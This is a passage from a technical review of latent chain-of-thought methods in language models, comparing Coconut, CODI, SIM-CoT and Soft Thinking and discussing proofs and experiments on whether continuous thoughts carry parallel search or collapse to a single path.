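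Both tasks end with the prompt "The answer is:", and CODI compares the two runs at the colon. By that position the teacher has been able to attend to every written step, so its hidden states should reflect the results of the reasoning. If *h*ₗᵀ and *h*ₗˢ are the teacher's and the student's hidden states at layer *l*, and there are *M* layers, the matching loss is

L(match) = (1/*M*) Σₗ |*h*ₗᵀ − *h*ₗˢ|.

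The total loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's text loss, the student's answer loss and this matching term. The matching term changes only the student's side, so the student moves towards the teacher.

The training signal for Coconut's thoughts thus comes from the text that follows them, including any remaining written steps, while the signal for CODI's comes from the answer and from a target at one later position. CODI also leaves out the last written step in the teacher's version. Otherwise the teacher could copy the final result from that step, and its hidden state at the colon would contain little else. When Shen, Yan and colleagues left the last step in, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Without the matching loss, accuracy was 24.5%.

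With the complete method, GPT-2 scored nearly as high as with written reasoning (44.1%) and answered 2.7 times as fast. Llama-3.2-1B scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% with written reasoning. CODI still has to produce its thoughts one after another during training, but it usually needs fewer passes through the data. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* trained CODI on ProsQA for ten epochs in about 5 GPU-hours, compared with 50 epochs for Coconut.

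CODI is good evidence that continuous thoughts can replace written steps, at least on short problems. Aswal and colleagues found that removing its thoughts lowered its GSM8K score by 17 to 21 points but did not lower its ProsQA score. CODI offers less support for parallel search. When Shen, Yan and colleagues applied the output head to the thoughts, they often found the intermediate results of the standard solution. Among correctly answered problems with one intermediate result, that result was among the top five tokens 97.1% of the time. For problems with three, the match rate was 75.0%. These results are successive values in one calculation, so a model following a single line of reasoning would also need them.

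### Whether the method survives in larger models

Zhang and colleagues doubt that training can overcome the mismatch between hidden states and input embeddings in models above about 7 billion parameters, which usually have separate input and output matrices. They say that retraining such a model often leads to overfitting or makes it lose what it had learned. They tested hidden-state feedback on QwQ-32B without any further training, so the test could show only that some training is necessary.

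In the first larger models trained with Coconut, accuracy improved less than it had in GPT-2. When Hao and colleagues trained two Llama models with Coconut instead of on answers alone, GSM8K accuracy rose from 26.0% to 31.7% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 42.2% to 43.6% in the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-2 had gained 17.6 points, though with two continuous thoughts per reasoning step instead of one. They suggest that extensive training on language makes it harder for a larger model to switch to latent reasoning.

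CODI did much better at the same size. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, used CODI to train four models and also tested an addition of their own. In SIM-CoT, a second network has to write out each reasoning step from the corresponding thought alone, which gives every thought its own target. The second network is discarded after training. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Answer only | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
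|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.8 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.3 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter model gained over 20 points from continuous thoughts, so training can work despite the mismatch between the two spaces. The mismatch also doesn't explain why written reasoning scores higher. CODI trailed written reasoning by 0.7 points in GPT-2 and by 10.7 in the 3-billion-parameter model, though models in this size range usually share one matrix. At 8 billion parameters, where the matrices are separate, the gap was 10.6 points.

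The objection still partly applies to feeding back raw hidden states. CODI's small transforming network may help translate between the hidden-state and input-embedding spaces, and the hybrid method of Liu and colleagues depended much more on its token mixture at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Removing the transforming network lowered CODI's score by only 1.2 points in GPT-2, but GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and output layer, so that test doesn't show how much larger models depend on the network.

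Coconut's scores also vary between reports. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, Wei and colleagues obtained 33.2%, while Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, list 45.3%, taken from Shen, Yan and colleagues. Both scores are well below that of written reasoning. Wei and colleagues also found that Coconut could break down when they increased the number of thoughts, and with five, accuracy fell to 12.5%. The thoughts had become nearly identical, and decoding them gave mostly numbers and almost no operations. SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy on the 1-billion-parameter model to 42.2%, which suggests that part of the problem is the lack of a target for each thought.

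Reasoning length seems to matter more than model size. The training solutions in the table are bare equations, about 25 tokens long. Yerram and colleagues trained CODI on longer solutions that language models had written in ordinary prose. Llama-3.2-1B trained this way scored at best 28.4% on GSM8K, compared with 44.0% for written reasoning. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, it scored 9.9% versus 23.8% for written reasoning, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 14.5% versus about 53%. Allowing 20 thoughts instead of 10 did not help. These models are small enough that separate matrices are unlikely to be the cause of these gaps.

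The bare equations also lower the written baseline in these comparisons. Even the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 71.7% with written steps, while Shi and colleagues report 90.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, a model about a fifth of the size, when it reasons freely in ordinary text.

Continuous vectors can come closer to the accuracy of written steps if training ties them more tightly to those steps. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) give the model 150 latent positions, process them all together, and feed the resulting hidden states back into the same positions for several rounds. During training, the final state at each position has to predict a particular token of the written solution. Llama-3.2-3B reached 70.0% on GSM8K this way, compared with 71.5% for written steps, and also matched written reasoning when the solutions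 were full sentences. This is the strongest result so far for latent reasoning at that size. But the model is trained to reproduce one written solution, so its accuracy is not evidence that it searches several.

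## Proofs that one continuous thought can hold many search states

Coconut's probe could not show whether a thought contains several candidates or the model is only uncertain about one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower point, that a transformer could keep a whole set of candidates in one vector and extend all of them in a single forward pass. Three of the paper's six authors had also worked on Coconut.

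### The reachability construction

The problem is ProsQA without the invented words. The input lists the links of a directed graph, then names two candidate nodes and a root, and the model must output the candidate that can be reached from the root. Each node is one token, and each link takes three positions, one each for its source, target and edge marker.

Zhu and colleagues set all the parameters of a two-layer transformer by hand. They assume the embeddings are orthonormal: each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The dot product of a weighted sum of embeddings with one node's embedding therefore equals that node's weight in the sum. Each vector also has spare dimensions, called buffers, for copied information.

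The first layer only copies. At each edge marker, attention looks back one and two positions and puts the link's target and source into separate buffers. The second layer does the searching. It compares the current thought with the source stored at every edge marker. If the thought contains that source, the dot product is positive, the link receives high attention, and the layer adds the link's target to the thought. A feed-forward step then drops every node whose weight is below a small threshold and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. Finally, normalisation scales the vector to length 1. After *c* steps the thought is

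*t*_c = (1/√|*V*_c|) Σ *u*ᵥ,

where *V*_c is the set of nodes within *c* links of the root, |*V*_c| is the size of that set, and the sum runs over the embeddings *u*ᵥ of its members.

Take six nodes, A to F, with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→B. The root is A and the candidates are E and F. If each embedding is 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the thought develops like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
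|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1, after attention | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1, finished thought | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2, after attention | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Step 2, finished thought | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

In step 1, the two links that leave A share the attention equally. In step 2, five links leave A, B and C, and each gets a fifth of the attention. D gets two shares because both B and C lead to it, but the filter removes this advantage. The link F→B gets only a trace of attention because the thought doesn't contain F. Every unmatched position gets such a trace, which the table omits and the filter deletes. To answer, the model compares the two candidates' weights in the last thought, 0.45 for E and 0 for F, and picks E.

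Each finished thought points in the same direction as a plain average of token embeddings but has a different length. The average of five perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.45, so the thought lies outside the convex hull of the token embeddings.

### How many steps each method needs

Zhu and colleagues prove that one fixed set of weights solves every graph up to a chosen maximum size if the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on any shortest path between two nodes. The proof requires a limit on the input length and vectors with about as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. It also requires a feed-forward step that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, whereas most language models use smooth functions.

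The figure Zhu and colleagues give for written reasoning, on the order of *n*² steps for *n* nodes, is only an upper bound. It comes from earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that this many steps are enough for a transformer of fixed depth, but did not show that fewer would fail. Zhu and colleagues call it the best known result and leave a lower bound to future work, although Gu and Fu later cite it as a lower bound. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) also gives a procedure that takes at most on the order of *n*² steps, for a simplified model with limited attention.

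Shorter written searches are possible on graphs with few links. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) encodes breadth-first search in a chain whose length is proportional to |*E*| log |*V*|, where |*E*| is the number of links and |*V*| the number of nodes. For an average ProsQA puzzle, with 23 nodes and 36 links, that is about 163 tokens instead of 529, ignoring constant factors. The paper also proves that, for one family of graphs, no chain can be shorter by more than a constant factor. This proof covers only hard attention, in which each attention head attends to a single position. Because the reachability construction uses a different kind of transformer, which spreads attention over many links at once, the two results together do not prove that continuous thoughts need fewer steps.

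*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) comes closer to such a proof. It describes a computation as a network of operations. Latent reasoning can evaluate the network in a number of steps proportional to its depth, because one vector can hold the results of all the operations at the same level. The paper's construction for written reasoning handles one operation at a time, so the number of steps is proportional to the total number of operations.

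They also prove that written reasoning with a number of steps proportional to log *n* can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth. Latent reasoning with the same number of steps can solve everything in TC¹, which allows circuits whose depth grows with log *n* and includes graph reachability. Complexity theorists expect reachability to lie outside TC⁰ but have not proved it. If they are right, this number of steps is enough to solve reachability with latent reasoning but not with written reasoning. The result does not rule out that a somewhat longer written chain, such as one whose length grows with *n*, would be enough. The comparison also allows a different model for each input length and much wider vectors for larger inputs.

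### Whether training finds such thoughts

Training might never reach weights chosen by hand. In their follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) analyse training by reducing the second layer to one adjustable number, μ, which sets how strongly the thought attends to links whose source it contains. At μ = 0, the model ignores the graph.

The simplification depends on several assumptions. The first layer already copies correctly, the embeddings are orthonormal, and attention is linear, without the softmax that real models use. Training shuffles the node names so that it treats all nodes alike. At the start of each new step, the previous thought already holds every node within range at equal weight.

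The training data contain only one correct path per puzzle, and at each stage the loss rewards predicting the next node on that path, as in Coconut's curriculum. This might seem likely to teach the model to bet on a single node, but in most cases μ rises and then stops at a finite value. It changes in proportion to

*d*\* − *F*(μ),

where *d*\* is the number of links from already reached nodes to the correct next node, and *F*(μ) is the average of that number over all nodes, weighted by the model's current predictions. A larger μ shifts the predictions towards nodes with many incoming links, so *F* rises until it equals *d*\*.

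Suppose that in the six-node graph the thought holds A, B and C, and the correct next node is E. The reached nodes have one link to E and two to D. For this graph, the equation gives μ ≈ 0.89, and the next thought has weights of 0.58 on A, 1.09 on B and C, 1.02 on D, 0.51 on E and 0 on F. If μ had grown to 10, the model would assign D about 320 times the probability of E, only because D has two incoming links.

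μ grows without bound if no other node has more incoming links than the correct one, or if the loss rewards the model for predicting any node within range. It settles above zero only if *d*\* is larger than *F*(0), the average at the start of training.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the bound on μ leads to superposition. Their theorems support the weaker claim that, in this simplified model, the bound affects how strongly the predictions favour some nodes over others. One theorem shows that any positive μ, however large, gives some weight to every node within range, so the thought would contain all of them even without the bound.

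Another theorem covers the final answer. The model learns to add one signal for nodes in the thought and another for the two candidates in the question. Only the reachable candidate receives both, and its probability approaches 1. This extends to new graphs as long as no node outweighs the correct candidate by more than the largest margin in training.

Gu and Fu set the stricter goal of showing that training can reach the equal-weight sum itself at every step. A fixed weight for newly found nodes cannot produce this sum. If one old node has weight 1, two new nodes need a combined weight of 2 to match it. If three old nodes each have weight 0.58, two new nodes need a combined weight of 1.15. Gu and Fu prove that training finds the right adjustment if the loss compares every intermediate state with the correct sum.

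If the loss covers only the last state, the training signal weakens as it passes back through the layers. At layer *c* it shrinks roughly in proportion to *b*^(−(*D*−*c*−2)/2), where *b* is the average number of links leaving a node and *D* here is the number of search steps. With four links per node and eight steps, the signal at the first layer, *c* = 0, falls to about 1/64. In a three-step experiment, the last state's cosine similarity with the correct sum was about 0.7 when the loss covered every step, but about 0.36 when it covered only the last step.

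Gu and Fu's conclusion that supervising only the end provably cannot work is too strong, since a weak signal slows training but doesn't make success impossible. With three steps and four links per node, the formula predicts that the signal at the first layer is only halved. Like the earlier analysis, theirs assumes that the first layer copies perfectly. It also assumes random graphs so sparse that the search almost never reaches the same node twice.

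The larger limitation is that supervising every step requires the full set of reachable nodes for each training puzzle, so a program has to run the search beforehand. Coconut's training data contain only one node per step. The theorem therefore shows that a model can learn to imitate a parallel search. *Emergence of Superposition* addresses the harder case in which the model is trained only on single paths.

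### The width that parallel paths require

*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained to use mixtures of token embeddings instead of raw hidden states. The models' main task is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best of the eight sign patterns gives −2 − 1 + 4 = 1.

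Every possible running total has its own token. A written solution would be −2, −3, 1, and the model would have to choose −2 over 2 before it could easily tell which was better. Gozeten and colleagues instead train the model to produce an even mixture of 2 and −2, then an even mixture of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and finally the single token 1, so it doesn't have to choose until the last step.

They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task this way for *n* numbers if its vectors have 2ⁿ⁺¹ + *n* + 2 dimensions. Four numbers need 38 dimensions, and 20 numbers need more than two million. The width grows this fast because the number of running totals can double with each new number, and the construction stores them without overlap. It avoids an exponential number of steps but needs exponentially wide vectors. Reachability does not need such wide vectors because a graph of *n* nodes has at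 most *n* states to store.

Overlapping codes can save space, but according to Gozeten and colleagues, reliably recovering which *B* of *v* possible states a vector contains still takes a number of dimensions at least proportional to *B* log(*v*/*B*). For the largest GPT-2, this would limit a vector to a few hundred states if the unstated constant of proportionality is close to 1.

Their experiments with small two-layer models show the same dependence on width. The table gives percent accuracy on lists of four numbers, each with 16 possible sign patterns.

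| Sign patterns in the training mixture | 16 dimensions | 24 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary chain of thought) | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

Following all 16 patterns was no better than following one with 16 dimensions, but it gave the best result with 24. On a version of ProsQA that presents the graph directly instead of in sentences, mixtures scored 93.4%, compared with 90.0% for Coconut and 68.5% for written steps. The mixtures had an advantage because their targets came from a search over all the paths, as in Gu and Fu's per-step training.

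Gozeten and colleagues also analyse a method between ordinary sampling and full mixtures. At each step, the program draws *K* tokens at random according to their probabilities and feeds back the plain average of their embeddings. With *K* = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as *K* grows it approaches the full mixture. The aim is to estimate the probability of each final answer over all the chains the model might write. They prove that the expected squared error of one such run is at most 2 − 1/*K* times that of *K* separate chains. With *K* = 4, one run's error is at most 1.75 times that of four separate chains. The paths within a run are not independent, however, because the predictions used for each draw combine all of them.

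The proof assumes that the network responds linearly to mixtures, which Soft Thinking's derivation treats as an approximation. It also assumes that the latest token contains everything relevant about the earlier steps. This avoids the problem of pairing "add" with "8", because a running total of −3 already includes the effect of every earlier sign. In ordinary prose, the latest token rarely contains everything relevant, so the comparison with *K* chains does not apply to a frozen model reasoning in words.

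In practice, averaging several tokens added only a little on the sign task. Gozeten and colleagues trained a one-layer model on written steps, then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 52.6% with three tokens per step and to 49.0% with one.

### Keeping options open and computing exactly

The reachability proof shows that a thought can carry many candidates, but a calculation also needs each value to stay accurate. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that these two aims conflict. When a model picks a token, any error too small to change the choice disappears, because the next step starts from that token's exact embedding. A continuous thought passes the error on. If each step adds noise with an expected squared size of *s* and stretches earlier errors by a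 factor *L*, the expected squared error after *M* steps is

*s*(1 − *L*²ᴹ)/(1 − *L*²).

After six steps this is about 18*s* for *L* = 1.2 and 2.6*s* for *L* = 0.8.

Zou and colleagues measure certainty by the probability of the most likely next token, which they call the Symbolic Index. An index of 0.99 guarantees a large lead over the second token, so small errors rarely change which token the model picks. But they define ideal exploration as an even spread of probability over the valid options, and a high index puts nearly all the probability on one token. They conclude that a model gains precision only by exploring less, and use this to explain why Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA but not on GSM8K.

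They also added noise to GPT-2 models. The accuracy of written reasoning stayed level up to a certain amount of noise and then dropped sharply. Coconut's accuracy fell from the start, faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA. This is good evidence that choosing a token protects a calculation from small errors.

The general trade-off has weaker support. In the error formula, *L* is the largest factor by which a step can multiply an error, so the formula limits how much errors can grow but doesn't show that they must grow that much. When *L* is below 1, even this limit levels off. The index can also be low when one token is well ahead, for example when it has a probability of 0.40 and sixty others have 0.01 each. Coconut's index was low on GSM8K too, between 0.2 and 0.5, although arithmetic offers few alternatives worth keeping open, so low certainty may have causes other than exploration.

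CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GSM8K with GPT-2 after a single training stage, which is also hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit. Zou and colleagues present a theorem that latent reasoning needs a staged curriculum, but it assumes that a model trained without one learns from its own poor thoughts, which CODI's teacher prevents.

The reachability construction shows that a model can correct errors without choosing one candidate. Its filter removes small errors after every step and keeps all the reached nodes. This works because the nodes form a fixed list with known embeddings, so a threshold can separate reached nodes from noise. A model doing arithmetic would need a comparable way to separate valid intermediate results from errors.

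Xu and Sato identify a different drawback, the loss of randomness. Coconut produces the same thoughts every time it runs on the same question, while sampling tokens lets a model carry out a randomised algorithm, such as estimating how many solutions a logical formula has by testing random cases. Some counting problems are thought to have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. Xu and Sato prove that, if this is true, written reasoning can approximate certain counts in a reasonable number of steps but deterministic latent reasoning cannot. Drawing *K* tokens at each step, as Gozeten and colleagues do, would restore randomness.

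### From constructed weights to pretrained models

The reachability proof shows that one vector can, in principle, carry a parallel search. It also gives researchers reason to look for thoughts that overlap with the embeddings of all reached nodes, and for attention to the links that leave those nodes. Zhu and colleagues report both patterns in a two-layer model trained from scratch.

A pretrained model differs from the construction in important ways. GPT-2 has far more token embeddings than dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and it splits an invented name such as "brimpus" into several tokens. Pretraining also never trains the layers to expand several candidates from a single input. QwQ-32B almost stopped working when given plain averages of five tokens. The two-layer construction works with vectors that differ from plain averages only in length, because Zhu and colleagues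 chose its weights to read them.

Fine-tuning might create the missing mechanism, but the training theorems do not show that it would. They start from a simplified network in which copying already works, while a pretrained model starts from weights suited to a different kind of input. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models from scratch, success depended more on embedding width than on the number of layers. That agrees with the proofs, in which one or two layers can be enough but the vectors must be wide.

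## The case that models follow one path whatever the mixture

Two groups have studied what pretrained reasoning models do with mixtures, and both conclude that a frozen model continues from the most probable token in a mixture and that the other tokens have almost no effect. Wu and colleagues at Baidu posted their first results in August 2025, three months after Soft Thinking appeared. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues at the Mila institute in Montreal followed in April 2026.

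### A replication without the gains

Wu and colleagues ran the code released by Zhang and colleagues on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, with the same temperature, token filters and length limit. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and science and three in programming.

| Model | Ordinary tokens, sampled | Ordinary tokens, greedy | Mixtures |
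|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 71.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 |

Mixtures scored below ordinary sampling with every model. *LLMs Have a Heart of Stone* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, gives an average of 72.13 for mixtures with the DeepSeek model, but the eight individual scores average 71.50, the figure in the published version. Scores fell most in programming. The DeepSeek model dropped from 57.35% to 44.80% on LiveCodeBench and from 97.25% to 86.41% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises.

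The two groups' sampled scores for the DeepSeek model agree to within 0.02 points on five of the six benchmarks they share, so the disagreement lies in the mixture runs. Much of it probably comes from the stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues reported scores with their best Cold Stop settings, while Wu and colleagues mention only one stopping condition, that the end-of-thinking marker becomes the most probable token, so they apparently ran without Cold Stop.

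Wu and colleagues' results for QwQ-32B, 76.67% on AIME 2024 and 57.71% on LiveCodeBench, should therefore be compared with Zhang and colleagues' own runs without Cold Stop. Both scores are within four points of those runs and below the scores from ordinary sampling.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork-OR1-32B, left out GSM8K, and added AIME 2025 and a 40-problem set from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. They averaged scores over 32 runs per problem on these small competition sets, which makes their figures steadier than single-run scores.

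Wu and colleagues left out Soft Thinking's stopping rule, which a defender could fairly say the method needs. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues included a stopping rule when they reran QwQ-32B, and mixtures were still no more accurate than ordinary tokens. So there is little evidence that mixtures improve accuracy on this model, though low accuracy alone cannot show how the model processes a mixture.

### The output under a mixture and under its tokens

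Wu and colleagues begin with a competition problem. After "Okay," the model gave "so" a probability of 0.56 and "let" 0.44, and the program fed the mixture back as the model's next input. At the next step the model gave "I" a probability of 0.901 and "there" 0.058, both of which can follow "so". It gave "me", which would follow "let", less than one in a million. If the model had been extending both openings in proportion to their weights, words that follow "let" would have had a combined probability of about 0.44.

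To test this on a large scale, they had QwQ-32B solve the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 with mixtures and collected the predictions from nearly a million reasoning steps. They compared three forward passes: one with the mixture, one with only its most probable token, and one with only the runner-up. Let *P*(mix) be the probabilities for the next token after the mixture, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ those after each single token. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues state what parallel exploration would predict. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ on two tokens,

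*P*(mix) = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂.

This is the linearity condition from Soft Thinking's derivation, applied to a single step.

They measured how far apart two sets of probabilities are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For *P* and *Q* with midpoint *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*), summed over the vocabulary. The result is 0 when the two sets are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common.

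The divergence between *P*(mix) and *P*₁ clustered around 0, while the divergence between *P*(mix) and *P*₂ was often close to the maximum. Whenever the top token had a probability above 0.7, the model's output was almost the same as if it had received that token alone.

The strength of this evidence depends on how evenly the two tokens were mixed. The next table gives the divergences that parallel exploration would produce if the tokens led to entirely different continuations.

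| Weights in the mixture | Expected divergence from the top token's output | Expected divergence from the runner-up's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Any, if the model follows only the top token | 0 | 0.69 |

When the two tokens have weights of 0.95 and 0.05, a model that preserved both paths perfectly would produce nearly the same divergences as one that ignored the runner-up. Most mixtures in QwQ-32B are at least this uneven, so most of the million steps cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses. Steps are informative when the weights are closer and the tokens lead to different continuations. At 0.70 and 0.30, a model that preserved both paths should produce a divergence of 0.12, but Wu and colleagues found divergences consistently near 0 when the larger weight was about 0.70 or more.

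Below 0.7 the pattern is looser. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that at some steps the output after a mixture differs from the output after its top token. In the first version of the paper, they therefore hypothesized that the top token dominates particularly when the weights are highly concentrated. In the published version, they drop this qualification and conclude that language models cannot track several reasoning paths at once. The probe does not support so strong a conclusion, because it covered only one model and the other tokens did change the prediction at a minority of steps.

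### Following two tokens through the layers

A second experiment avoids the problem of uneven weights. Wu and colleagues chose steps where the top two tokens led to clearly different predictions, and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They again ran the mixture and each token separately, and used the logit lens to list the most likely next tokens at every layer. They then counted how many of each single token's top five predictions were among the mixture's top ten.

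A list of ten can hold both sets of five, so both proportions could be close to 1 in the last layer if the model kept both paths open.

Both proportions rose over the first two or three layers. After that, the top token's proportion climbed to 1.0, while the runner-up's fell to about 0.2. Some of that 0.2 is an artefact, because some predictions are plausible after either token. Wu and colleagues describe the network as a pruner that follows both paths at first and then removes one.

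The last-layer result is the paper's best evidence that the model discards an alternative. The two tokens had nearly equal weights, and the choice between them affected the next word. Yet all five predictions from the token with weight 0.6 remained, while almost none of those specific to the other token did.

The claim about the early layers is weaker. The input vector is a sum of the two embeddings, so traces of both tokens would appear in those layers even if the network did nothing useful with them. The logit lens is also imprecise there, because the output head was not trained to decode those layers.

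The probe also covers only the next token. Traces of the runner-up remain in the lower layers at that position, and later positions can reach them through attention, so a model could in principle pick up the runner-up's path some steps later. Neither experiment rules this out. But a model exploring both paths in parallel, as Soft Thinking's derivation requires, should already give the runner-up's continuations their share of the probability at the next step.

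### The greedy feedback loop

When a model responds to a mixture as if it were the top token, the effect compounds from one step to the next. In the town example, the model receives "so" and "let" but predicts only words that follow "so". The next mixture contains only those words, and the model again follows the most probable one. Each alternative is dropped after one token, so the model follows a single path. Wu and colleagues call this the greedy pitfall.

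Such a loop would explore less than ordinary sampling does. Suppose a solution has ten independent points at which the top token has a probability of 0.56. Sampling takes the top token at all ten in only about one run in 330, so repeated runs cover many different paths. A model in the greedy loop takes the top token at all ten in every run. Feeding back the whole distribution was supposed to preserve the alternatives, but the model would then never follow them.

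To check for the loop in generated text, Wu and colleagues joined the top token from each Soft Thinking step into a transcript and compared it with the text that greedy decoding produces for the same problem. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Over openings of 32 to 1,024 tokens, the Soft Thinking transcripts were much closer to the greedy text than sampled reasoning was. The similarity declined with length, so mixtures do eventually lead the model to different text.

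The accuracy scores of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fit this account. Its average score with mixtures was within 0.1 points of its average with greedy decoding. On the three programming benchmarks, Wu and colleagues' scores with mixtures (86.41%, 87.93% and 44.80%) were also close to the greedy scores that Zhang and colleagues reported for this model in the original paper (87.19%, 87.54% and 43.36%).

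The other two models fit less well. Mixtures scored 2.4 points above greedy decoding with Skywork-OR1-32B and 2.6 points below it with QwQ-32B. Greediness doesn't explain the poor QwQ score, because greedy decoding slightly beat sampling on that model, and mixtures that simply reproduced greedy decoding would have done the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B may be overfitted to the mathematics benchmarks, which would explain why greedy decoding does well on them but not why mixtures do worse. Something else must have lowered the score, perhaps the repetition that Zhang and colleagues saw when they ran mixtures without Cold Stop.

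The loop therefore describes the usual direction of the reasoning better than it explains the accuracy. Wu and colleagues also found that adding randomness to the mixing weights raised accuracy, which suggests that the lack of variety had lowered it.

### Swapping the mixture for its top token

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for signs that QwQ-32B internally represents the alternatives in a mixture, and repeated the tests on Qwen2-1.5B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each model solved problems once with mixtures and once with greedy decoding. Every 50 steps, they applied the logit lens at five evenly spaced layers and computed the entropy of the resulting probabilities. If a model kept several candidates open, they expected higher entropy with mixtures than with ordinary tokens.

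The two profiles were nearly identical, with high entropy in the early and middle layers and almost none at the last. This is evidence against a large difference in processing, but the test is fairly coarse, because the two runs could produce different text and the averages include all the steps at which the model was certain of the next token. High entropy in a middle layer also occurs with ordinary tokens, so it may mean only that the network has not finished its prediction.

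Their second test controls for the text. Every 50 steps during a Soft Thinking run, they ran the model twice with the same earlier inputs, once with the current mixture and once with the embedding of its top token. Averaged over layers, steps and problems, the hidden states from the two passes had a cosine similarity of 0.996. The KL divergence between their logit-lens predictions was at most about 0.1 and dropped to about 0.0001 in the middle layers.

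Replacing one mixture therefore changes almost nothing in QwQ-32B. But both passes share all the earlier mixtures, so the test would miss an effect that builds up over many steps. The measurements also come mostly from the opening part of the reasoning, because the runs stopped at 2,048 tokens, while the model needed about 4,300 tokens on average for a MATH500 problem and over 13,000 for an AIME problem.

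According to the caption, the main entropy and KL curves cover a sample of 500 problems, but the appendix says they come from five selected problems. Separate results for the complete datasets support the same conclusion, so the discrepancy matters little. In the Llama model, the KL divergence was near zero from layer 20 of 80 onward.

### Discarding alternatives or having few to discard

A cosine similarity of 0.996 could mean that the network removes the other tokens from the mixture, or that those tokens had little weight to begin with. The low average entropy of QwQ-32B's mixing weights suggests the second explanation. For a mixture of two tokens, an entropy of 0.18 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) corresponds to weights of about 0.955 and 0.045.

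If the two embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between such a mixture and its top token is

0.955 / √(0.955² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.999.

The two inputs are thus almost the same before the network processes them. A network that preserved every component could still produce hidden states with a similarity near 0.996. A similarity this high shows that mixtures make little difference in normal use, but cannot show that the model collapses them.

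The standard deviation of the entropy was 0.34, nearly twice the mean of 0.18, which implies that many steps had almost no uncertainty and some had a good deal. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. Given the mean, at most about a quarter of the measured steps can have had an entropy that high.

Some of the certainty may come from the temperature setting. All three groups used a temperature of 0.6, which means they divided the scores by 0.6 before the softmax. If the program applies this before mixing, weights of 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.80 and 0.20. A higher temperature would make the mixture more even.

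Flatter weights might lead to more parallel exploration if the model merely has few alternatives to preserve, but if it discards alternatives, they would only give it more to discard. Telling these explanations apart requires mixtures that are far from a single token, such as the 0.6 and 0.4 mixtures of Wu and colleagues. In those, the runner-up had plenty of weight at the input but almost no influence on the output.

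Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave equal weights to the top three, ten or fifteen tokens. They report that the hidden states in the middle layers of QwQ-32B still came close to those for the top token alone, and that with fifteen tokens the entropy profile was indistinguishable from that of ordinary reasoning. This suggests that uneven weights do not fully explain why models follow one path. Backour later traced the collapse of mixtures to the architecture, training and repeated feedback.

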